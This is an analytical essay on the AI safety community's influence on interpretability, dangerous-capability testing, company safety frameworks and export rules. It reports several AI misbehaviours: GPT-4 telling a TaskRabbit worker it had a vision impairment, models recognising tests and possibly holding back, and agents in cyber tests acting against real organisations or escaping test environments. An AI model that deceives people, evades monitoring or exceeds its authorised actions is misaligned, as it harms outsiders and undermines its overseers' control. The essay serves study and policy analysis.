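Cases like this may become more common. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos Preview, the model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without stating it. The rate was about 0.3% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions, which suggests that the method detects something real. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor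 than its predecessor's.

Until recently, investigators could learn most of what they needed by reading what a model wrote. That is becoming less true, so the same interpretability research will be worth more than it was in 2025. Researchers are building tools for this problem. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for example, describes a method that identifies words that are active inside a model but absent from its output.

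### Would commercial demand have built the field?

Chris Olah did more than anyone to found mechanistic interpretability. According to Amodei, Olah was among the first to try to understand all the pieces of a network systematically, initially at Google and then at OpenAI. When Amodei, Olah and others founded Anthropic, they made this work central to the company and shifted its focus to language models. Safety funders supported research elsewhere, including through the MATS training programme, where Nanda has supervised many newcomers.

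Businesses had their own reasons to want explanations of AI. Amodei notes that some mortgage decisions legally require an explanation, which keeps opaque models out of that market. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017. But this demand mostly produced tools that show which parts of an input affected an output, for example that an applicant's income counted against a loan. A bank can use these tools without understanding the network, and they would be little help in finding a hidden aim.

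Academics came closer to what Anthropic does now. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues at MIT matched neurons in image networks to recognisable concepts. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yann LeCun and others used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder on a small language model. These researchers didn't need the safety community to come up with their ideas.

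Any one of the researchers who did interpretability work on large models was probably replaceable, but it is much less clear that all of them were. The work requires access to a developer's weights, a lot of computing power and managers willing to wait years for something useful. Many of the apparent rivals also came from the AI safety community. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who published their work on sparse autoencoders in language models a few weeks before Anthropic did in 2023, were safety researchers too. Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic before joining DeepMind. Dan Mossing, who helped to lead OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, is now a co-author of Anthropic's work on English descriptions.

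Some companies now specialise in interpretability, and one of them, Goodfire, devised a technique that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5. Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability research. So there is a market today, but it appeared after safety researchers had spent years developing the methods.

Without Olah and the safety funders, companies would probably still have adopted misuse probes, perhaps a year or two later. The method came from academia, and any company with a powerful model wants a cheap way to catch abuse. Members of Nanda's team did much of the work on Gemini's probes, so the safety community probably sped up adoption somewhat. Monitoring a frontier model's features during training would probably have started several years later, if at all. Few customers would pay for it, and no group outside the safety community seems to have been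 close to doing it.

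## Why do companies and governments now test for dangerous capabilities?

Companies would by now be testing whether their models can help with hacking and weapons even without the safety community, because security and biosecurity specialists wanted such tests for their own reasons. Tests of whether a model can copy itself or deceive its overseers come almost entirely from safety researchers. They probably also sped up the practice of letting outsiders, including governments, test models before release.

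### How to build a dangerous capability evaluation

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, explained the method in a 2024 conversation with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Evaluators begin with a scenario in which something very bad might happen and work out what a model would have to do in it. For example, a model spreading on its own might need to pay a criminal group for servers while the government tries to stop it. Evaluators can't let a model do that for real, so they devise a safe task that needs similar skills. The most realistic tasks might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars to run, so evaluators also look for short ones that capture the hardest steps. Each simplification makes the test cheaper but less representative of the original danger.

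Good tasks are hard to write. In *Bounty diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*, METR asked for tasks that would take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20, with no bugs or loopholes. An Anthropic research engineer who tried one of METR's tasks spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work and scored nothing. Existing exams are a poor substitute, because passing a medical exam is much better evidence that a person could do the job well than that a model could.

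The evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes described watching a model fail, asking whether slightly different tools would have let it succeed, and supplying them. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples of the behaviour they want to see. If they can't, a person may pick the best of several answers or correct a kind of mistake that fine-tuning would probably remove. They want to estimate what the model could do once other people have spent months improving how they use it.

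Finally, evaluators need to know what a score means. Barnes's team decided in advance that the threshold would be whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. Even a score of zero needs interpretation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's model failed all 100 trials of replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. If the trials were equally hard, a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the result doesn't rule out a 3% success rate, which would matter if thousands of people tried to get the model to replicate.

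### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Barnes's team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a simple program let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. GPT-4's tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its own traces. It was ineffective at replicating itself.

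However, ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the version OpenAI was about to release, and OpenAI's report acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later set out the team's method in full. A summary of that work, *ARC Evals new report*, says that the released GPT-4, which the team could check only after its release, completed three more tasks than the early version. The team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could bring the model close to the threshold without fine-tuning.

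One exchange from the test became famous. A worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, asked whether the customer was a robot. The customer was GPT-4, which wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI's short account, which Cox repeated in Vice, ended with the worker supplying the answer GPT-4 had requested.

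The full transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic. According to the prompt, GPT-4 could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt included a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250. A researcher did the browsing on the model's instructions. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login, GPT-4 planned to hand it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve it. The worker asked whether the client was a robot only after solving one puzzle and seeing the site present another. The second puzzle timed out before GPT-4 could submit the solution, and the researcher ended the session.

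The idea of hiring someone did not come from GPT-4, and the model never got into the account. It did generate the lie, and nothing in the published prompt told it to deceive the worker, though it was already using a false name. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) rightly points out how much the researchers arranged, but one excuse given to one paid worker is too little evidence for its conclusion that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting people to do things for it.

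Barnes's team expected models to be able to browse the web soon, and by June 2023 ChatGPT had plug-ins for it. Having a person browse for GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable way to study a slightly better system, but it made the episode poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone. For the later report, the team no longer helped models that got stuck and intervened only to get past refusals.

### From one small team to two governments

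Researchers were discussing such tests before the public had heard of them. In February 2023, Jade Leung of OpenAI and two others organised a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. That May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing for nine capabilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons, deceiving people and what they called self-proliferation. They wanted developers to delay or pause training, as well as release, if the results were bad, and to bring in outside auditors. The paper's 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC.

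| Date | Step | Who led it | Link to earlier safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude | Beth Barnes | Barnes had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues publish their proposal | Toby Shevlane, Google DeepMind | Paul Christiano and researchers from GovAI were co-authors |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth takes charge of Britain's AI taskforce | Rishi Sunak's government | Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI"; Christiano joined the advisory board |
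| November 2023 | At the Bletchley Park summit, leading companies agree to government testing before release; Britain and the United States announce institutes | The two governments | Britain's institute grew out of the taskforce |
| April 2024 | The institutes agree to test models jointly | The two governments | Christiano became head of safety at the American institute |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the American institute | The institute and the companies | Many safety staff at both companies favoured outside tests |

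ARC Evals became an independent non-profit called METR in late 2023. Leung moved to the British institute, AISI, and became its chief technology officer in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had led early work on RLHF for language models, became its chief scientist. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, and late that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

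These careers show that officials relied on safety researchers to run the tests, but officials might have been interested in testing anyway. The tests themselves are better evidence of influence. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tasks for measuring whether a model can replicate itself. Barnes's team had asked a very similar question about GPT-4. A government that had learned about AI risk only from its spies and cyber experts would probably not have started by testing for self-replication.

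### Who else wanted tests?

Security firms have long hired "red teams" to probe their clients' systems for weak points. OpenAI borrowed the practice, and from August 2022 it recruited outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to test GPT-4. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Others compared it with search engines on questions useful to weapon-makers and found that in some cases GPT-4 saved several hours of research. ARC's test was one part of this programme, and the rest could have gone ahead without it.

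Biosecurity specialists had their own concerns about AI. In 2022, chemists at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed the goal of a program designed to avoid toxic molecules. Within six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They did this for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, without prompting from the AI safety community. In cybersecurity, DARPA had already held a contest for automated hacking systems in 2016.

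OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is a less independent precedent, because much of it came from the same community. In February 2019, the company held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It then released bigger versions in stages until November while outside researchers studied misuse. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2, had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jack Clark, who helped explain the policy, later co-wrote the proposal with Shevlane.

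Machine learning researchers also routinely built benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models, so somebody would have made one out of hacking puzzles anyway. Barnes complains that most benchmarks are designed with no particular danger in mind, so a high score may be weak evidence of harm. After ChatGPT made ministers care about the issue, the White House announced in May 2023 a public red-teaming event for chatbots at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Nobody had to believe in runaway AI to support such an event.

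### Which tests would exist anyway?

Cyber and weapons tests would probably have arrived anyway within a year or so of when they did. Some evidence for this is that the American institute kept testing under the Trump administration, which had little sympathy for the safety community. In 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, including how often it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

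Private firms build such tests too. *The Offensive Frontier*, from the defence contractor Booz Allen, scores models on finding software flaws and on how far they get through an attack on a live network. A security company would want to sell this kind of product in any world with capable models.

Tests for replication and deception are a different case. OpenAI called the replication risk "speculative" in 2023, and a company worried about criminals has no obvious reason to test whether a model would hide its traces from its own developer. Commercial interest in AI agents would have led to tests of long tasks, which involve some of the skills a model would need to replicate. But tests for behavior such as deliberate underperformance make sense only to someone who thinks the model might work against its testers. Without safety researchers, I expect nobody would have made a serious effort to build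 these tests until real incidents forced them to, perhaps two or three years later.

Without AI safety work, outside testing before release would probably have started later. OpenAI would have hired security contractors regardless, but contractors investigate what the client asks and report to the client, whereas ARC Evals chose its own question and published its method. Intelligence and cyber agencies would eventually have wanted early access to models that can hack, though probably not by February 2024, when the best models were still mediocre at hacking. A delay of one to three years is plausible, and governments would then have started testing at about the time the models became dangerous.

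### Two models and a hardened network

Britain's latest cyber test draws on both traditions. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began with public hacking puzzles, then built its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to break through. AISI reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

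AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, although its builders had planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

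| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Steady progress can produce an abrupt jump like this one, from never to always, because small gains on each step compound over a long task. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, with no retries, finishes 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 72%. AISI was still surprised, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

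The test was easier for the models in some ways because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders were watching the network. A company with alert security staff might have caught them. Still, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is roughly what Zero Energy measures. These models still have limits on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges and none of its hardest.

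### Can anyone rely on the results?

A common objection is that tests understate what a model can do. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better. Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate capped how much text a model could process per task, and AISI has since found that raising such caps changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

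Evaluators reply that they add a margin for error by helping the model and fixing its trivial mistakes. Barnes's team forecast how many new abilities the public would discover in GPT-4 after its release, and the actual number was at the low end of the forecast, which is fairly encouraging. But Barnes said in 2024 that nobody had a systematic way to rule out an overlooked trick.

Models can also recognise tests, as Anthropic's work on Claude showed. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. In a test of ability, recognising the test matters only if the model then holds back. A model can't fake a break-in just because it knows the network is simulated, so a success like the one on Zero Energy is still informative if the testers check for cheating. AISI has found cheating in all its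 cyber evaluations. Failures are harder to trust because the model may have held back. Fine-tuning a model on the tasks makes holding back more difficult, but there is no such remedy for tests of what a model is inclined to do, which Shevlane and colleagues expected to be the hardest to build.

Tests can also give false assurance. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might release risky models because they trusted the tests too much, or train models to pass them, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. METR had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything. People who heard that ARC had tested GPT-4 could easily have assumed that it had cleared the released model. The best answer to this worry is to treat a model's failure at a dangerous task as weak evidence of safety. Testers can reduce the confusion further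 by stating which version they had, for how long and with what access. Barnes also wanted companies to pass an evaluation before training a much larger model, because using such a model internally could be almost as risky as releasing it.

Testing can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. In 2026, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later traced an attempted software supply-chain attack to Claude Mythos 5. It published an account of the incident and tightened the security of its tests, but says more work remains.

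## Have company safety frameworks changed what companies do?

Safety frameworks have led companies to build safeguards, mostly against biological weapons, that they would otherwise have built later or not at all. OpenAI's framework probably also slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026. But companies write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its models had not yet reached the capability levels at which it expected the promise to be hard to keep.

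### How an if-then promise works

Each if-then promise in a framework specifies a dangerous capability, a test that should detect it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Without the last part, a framework does little more than state the company's intentions.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when METR was called ARC Evals, uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could help someone build one, its developer should make sure that users can't get this help and that thieves can't steal the weights. If the developer can't prevent misuse, it should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it should protect the weights as well as possible and not train any more such models until its security improves.

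Anthropic (2023) turned the idea into a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that would probably keep out criminals and make theft expensive even for governments. It would release the model only if expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

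Anthropic added a safety margin in case a model became dangerous between tests. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could then reach no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, staff had to stop training and check whether it was a false alarm.

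### Where the idea came from

Anthropic adopted its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal. But Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and wrote that its commitments followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

Governments were also pushing companies to adopt policies like these. Leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and the British government was calling for "responsible capability scaling" before the Bletchley summit. Companies would probably have published some kind of policy on dangerous capabilities by the end of that year anyway. The promise to stop if safeguards fell behind looks much more like the safety community's contribution.

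OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic (2026) counts the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks as evidence that its own policy encouraged others. That is plausible, but ARC Evals was advising several parties in 2023, so the companies may instead have had a common source.

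### What the biology rules changed

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a framework changing a product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the danger threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4's knowledge of weapons, so it turned on the safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous biology content. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

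Anthropic says that it developed these classifiers to comply with the policy. It has an interest in saying so, but an older document supports the claim. In October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 safeguards that included real-time classifiers for both requests and answers. No law required classifiers at the time, and few customers would have asked for them, because they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Without the policy, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 with lighter protection and added classifiers later.

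Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may well be right, but a standard constrains a company less if the company can change it shortly before it applies.

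OpenAI gave its first "High" biology rating to ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. Like Anthropic, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Its framework required them before release. But Anthropic had already set a public example, and OpenAI would have looked reckless releasing a similar model with much weaker protection. The framework probably made the safeguards more thorough, but it's less clear that OpenAI would have released the model without them if it had no framework.

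### A restricted release that no rule required

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. This was the company's most cautious decision, but its safety framework did not require it. The 2023 version of the framework listed cyberattacks among the misuses that testers had to rule out. By 2025, Anthropic had moved hacking to a list of capabilities to keep assessing, with no fixed threshold, and said only that it might consider restricting access. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems, but not hacking.

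So Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its safety framework, presumably because it feared that hackers would misuse the model and that customers and officials would react badly if they did. The case shows that a company can be careful without a rule requiring it, and that the framework did not cover the danger that turned out to be most urgent.

The separate terms for Fable and Mythos in November 2026 came only partly from Anthropic's safety policy. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its biology classifiers and to vet the users it exempts from them, and the idea of giving vetted researchers access to risky biology goes back to the 2023 version. The policy has no similar requirement for the blocks on hacking. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for this arrangement, because security firms and biologists will pay for abilities that it can't safely sell to everyone.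 Some version of the two-tier system would probably exist without the policy.

### Why OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had more than one cause, but the order of events helps to separate the causes. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It let some of this work resume only under tighter controls.

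Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's framework covers development at that level, so the company had to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

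Between those dates, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that it was not simply reacting to the break-in. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework, which suggests the framework alone did not call for all of these pauses.

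OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The framework best explains the special treatment of Astra, while the incidents best explain most of the other measures. Without a framework, OpenAI would almost certainly still have stopped some work in July and September, but it might have kept developing Astra under ordinary security because no outsider would have known about the test results. OpenAI reports that the measures brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

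Anthropic is a rough comparison case. It had also seen models escape from test environments, and its Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic had no hacking threshold and no longer had a general promise to pause, so OpenAI's framework may explain the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI's incident was more embarrassing.

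The law complicates this further. Since January 2026, California has forbidden developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have faced a legal problem as well as bad publicity if it had ignored its own "Critical" rule. A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes this.

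### Promises that became weaker

The table lists the main documented changes that loosened a promise. Most come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), partly because Anthropic keeps better public records than its rivals.

| Date | Company | Before | After | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests at least every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Tests every six months, with no fixed margin | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and nobody could measure the margin reliably |
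| October 2024 | Anthropic | Early signs of self-replication trigger stronger safeguards | They trigger more testing | Abilities at that level did not need the safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Define the next safety level before training models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards change | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion counts as a core risk | The framework no longer covers persuasion | Other company rules deal with it |
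| April 2025 | OpenAI | No stated exception for rivals' behaviour | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI would still keep its safeguards more protective |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security must stop most sophisticated insiders | Security need not stop them | Theft by insiders adds little to the main risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain competitive situations | One company pausing alone might make the world less safe |
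| July 2026 | Anthropic | All regular-clearance staff see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | A growing company needs to restrict sensitive information |

Some of these changes look like sensible corrections. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and a company that rushes its tests to meet a deadline may learn less from them. Anthropic also tightened some rules, for example by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall that the company had updated its framework. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes OpenAI's clause on rivals, which at least made the exception public before anyone used it.

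In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, making it easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. The old version applied to models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace the scarce experts such a team would need. A model that helps experts a great deal without replacing them could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

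### What happened to the promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for company safety policies, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The 2025 version narrowed the commitment. Anthropic would stop training a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready, but it could continue training even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

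The February 2026 version makes a delay depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
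- Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

This leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to pause in such a race, though it added a sentence in April to make clear that it remains free to.

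Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, though it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some safeguards at the higher levels were also probably more than any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

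People disagree about whether the promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy was as firm as it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones. The 2023 text supports the commenter. Its only exception for a competitor was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards global catastrophe. By 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

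ARC Evals had foreseen this problem and proposed a stricter exception. A company could cite reckless rivals as a reason to continue only if it had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this idea. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, it must analyse the competition in a published report, and its board and an independent trust must approve.

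The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely agree, but worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Both points seem right. Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause, during which it could lose its place among the leading companies. It is weaker for a short pause, since OpenAI stopped important work for weeks later that year and remained a leading developer.

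### From company policy to law

Four sets of rules now expect large developers to have a framework.

| Rules | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | Signatories write a framework, assess severe risks and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
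| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

Computing thresholds partly determine which developers these rules cover. The European code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. According to a news report on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, the EU gained powers in August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

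These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but not much harder to weaken it. California lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Less than two months after that law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The large companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, and OpenAI wrote a separate document in May 2026 for the Californian and European rules. A company can therefore put its ambitious goals in one document and promise regulators only what the law requires.

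### Did frameworks help or delay stronger laws?

ARC Evals hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would give governments tested practices to borrow and experienced people to hire. Anthropic believes this partly happened. The laws are evidence for this, because they require companies to publish thresholds, assessments and safeguards, much as the leading companies were already doing. A law is easier to pass when the companies it covers already do most of what it requires, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A year earlier, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

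Critics feared from the start that voluntary policies would take the place of something better. *RSPs are pauses done right* shows why. It argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent proposal and should support scaling policies as a first step. ARC Evals edited its own page a month after publication to clarify that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation. New York later provided some evidence for the critics. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version without the ban, closer to California's law, which had made existing company practice a legal requirement. Without California's law, New York would have had no ready-made weaker alternative.

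Still, the veto of SB 1047 suggests that political opposition was the main obstacle to strong laws, not the frameworks. Anthropic also blames a political climate that put competitiveness first. The frameworks most likely led American states to pass modest laws a year or two sooner, but somewhat hurt the chances of stronger proposals. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 and would have regulated these models without the frameworks, but it would have had to work out more of the details itself.

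The models' behavior may now be changing the politics. In September 2026, three weeks after disclosing its first pause, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A regulator that set those requirements itself could stop a company from lowering its own threshold just before a model reached it.

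## Did safety researchers cause the US controls on chip exports?

The United States would have restricted China's chip industry even without the AI safety community, because it had already started. But people from a think tank that safety funders set up are a large part of why the October 2022 rules stopped sales of the best AI chips to all of China, and why the rules came before ChatGPT. These people mainly wanted to keep America ahead. It is much harder to say whether the rules made severe harm from AI less likely.

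### What the rules restricted

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department limited the chips China could buy and the chips it could make. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, or goods for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories making the most advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. The department would normally refuse the licence if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans also needed permission to work with such factories. The rules covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so they also restricted sales to China by Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

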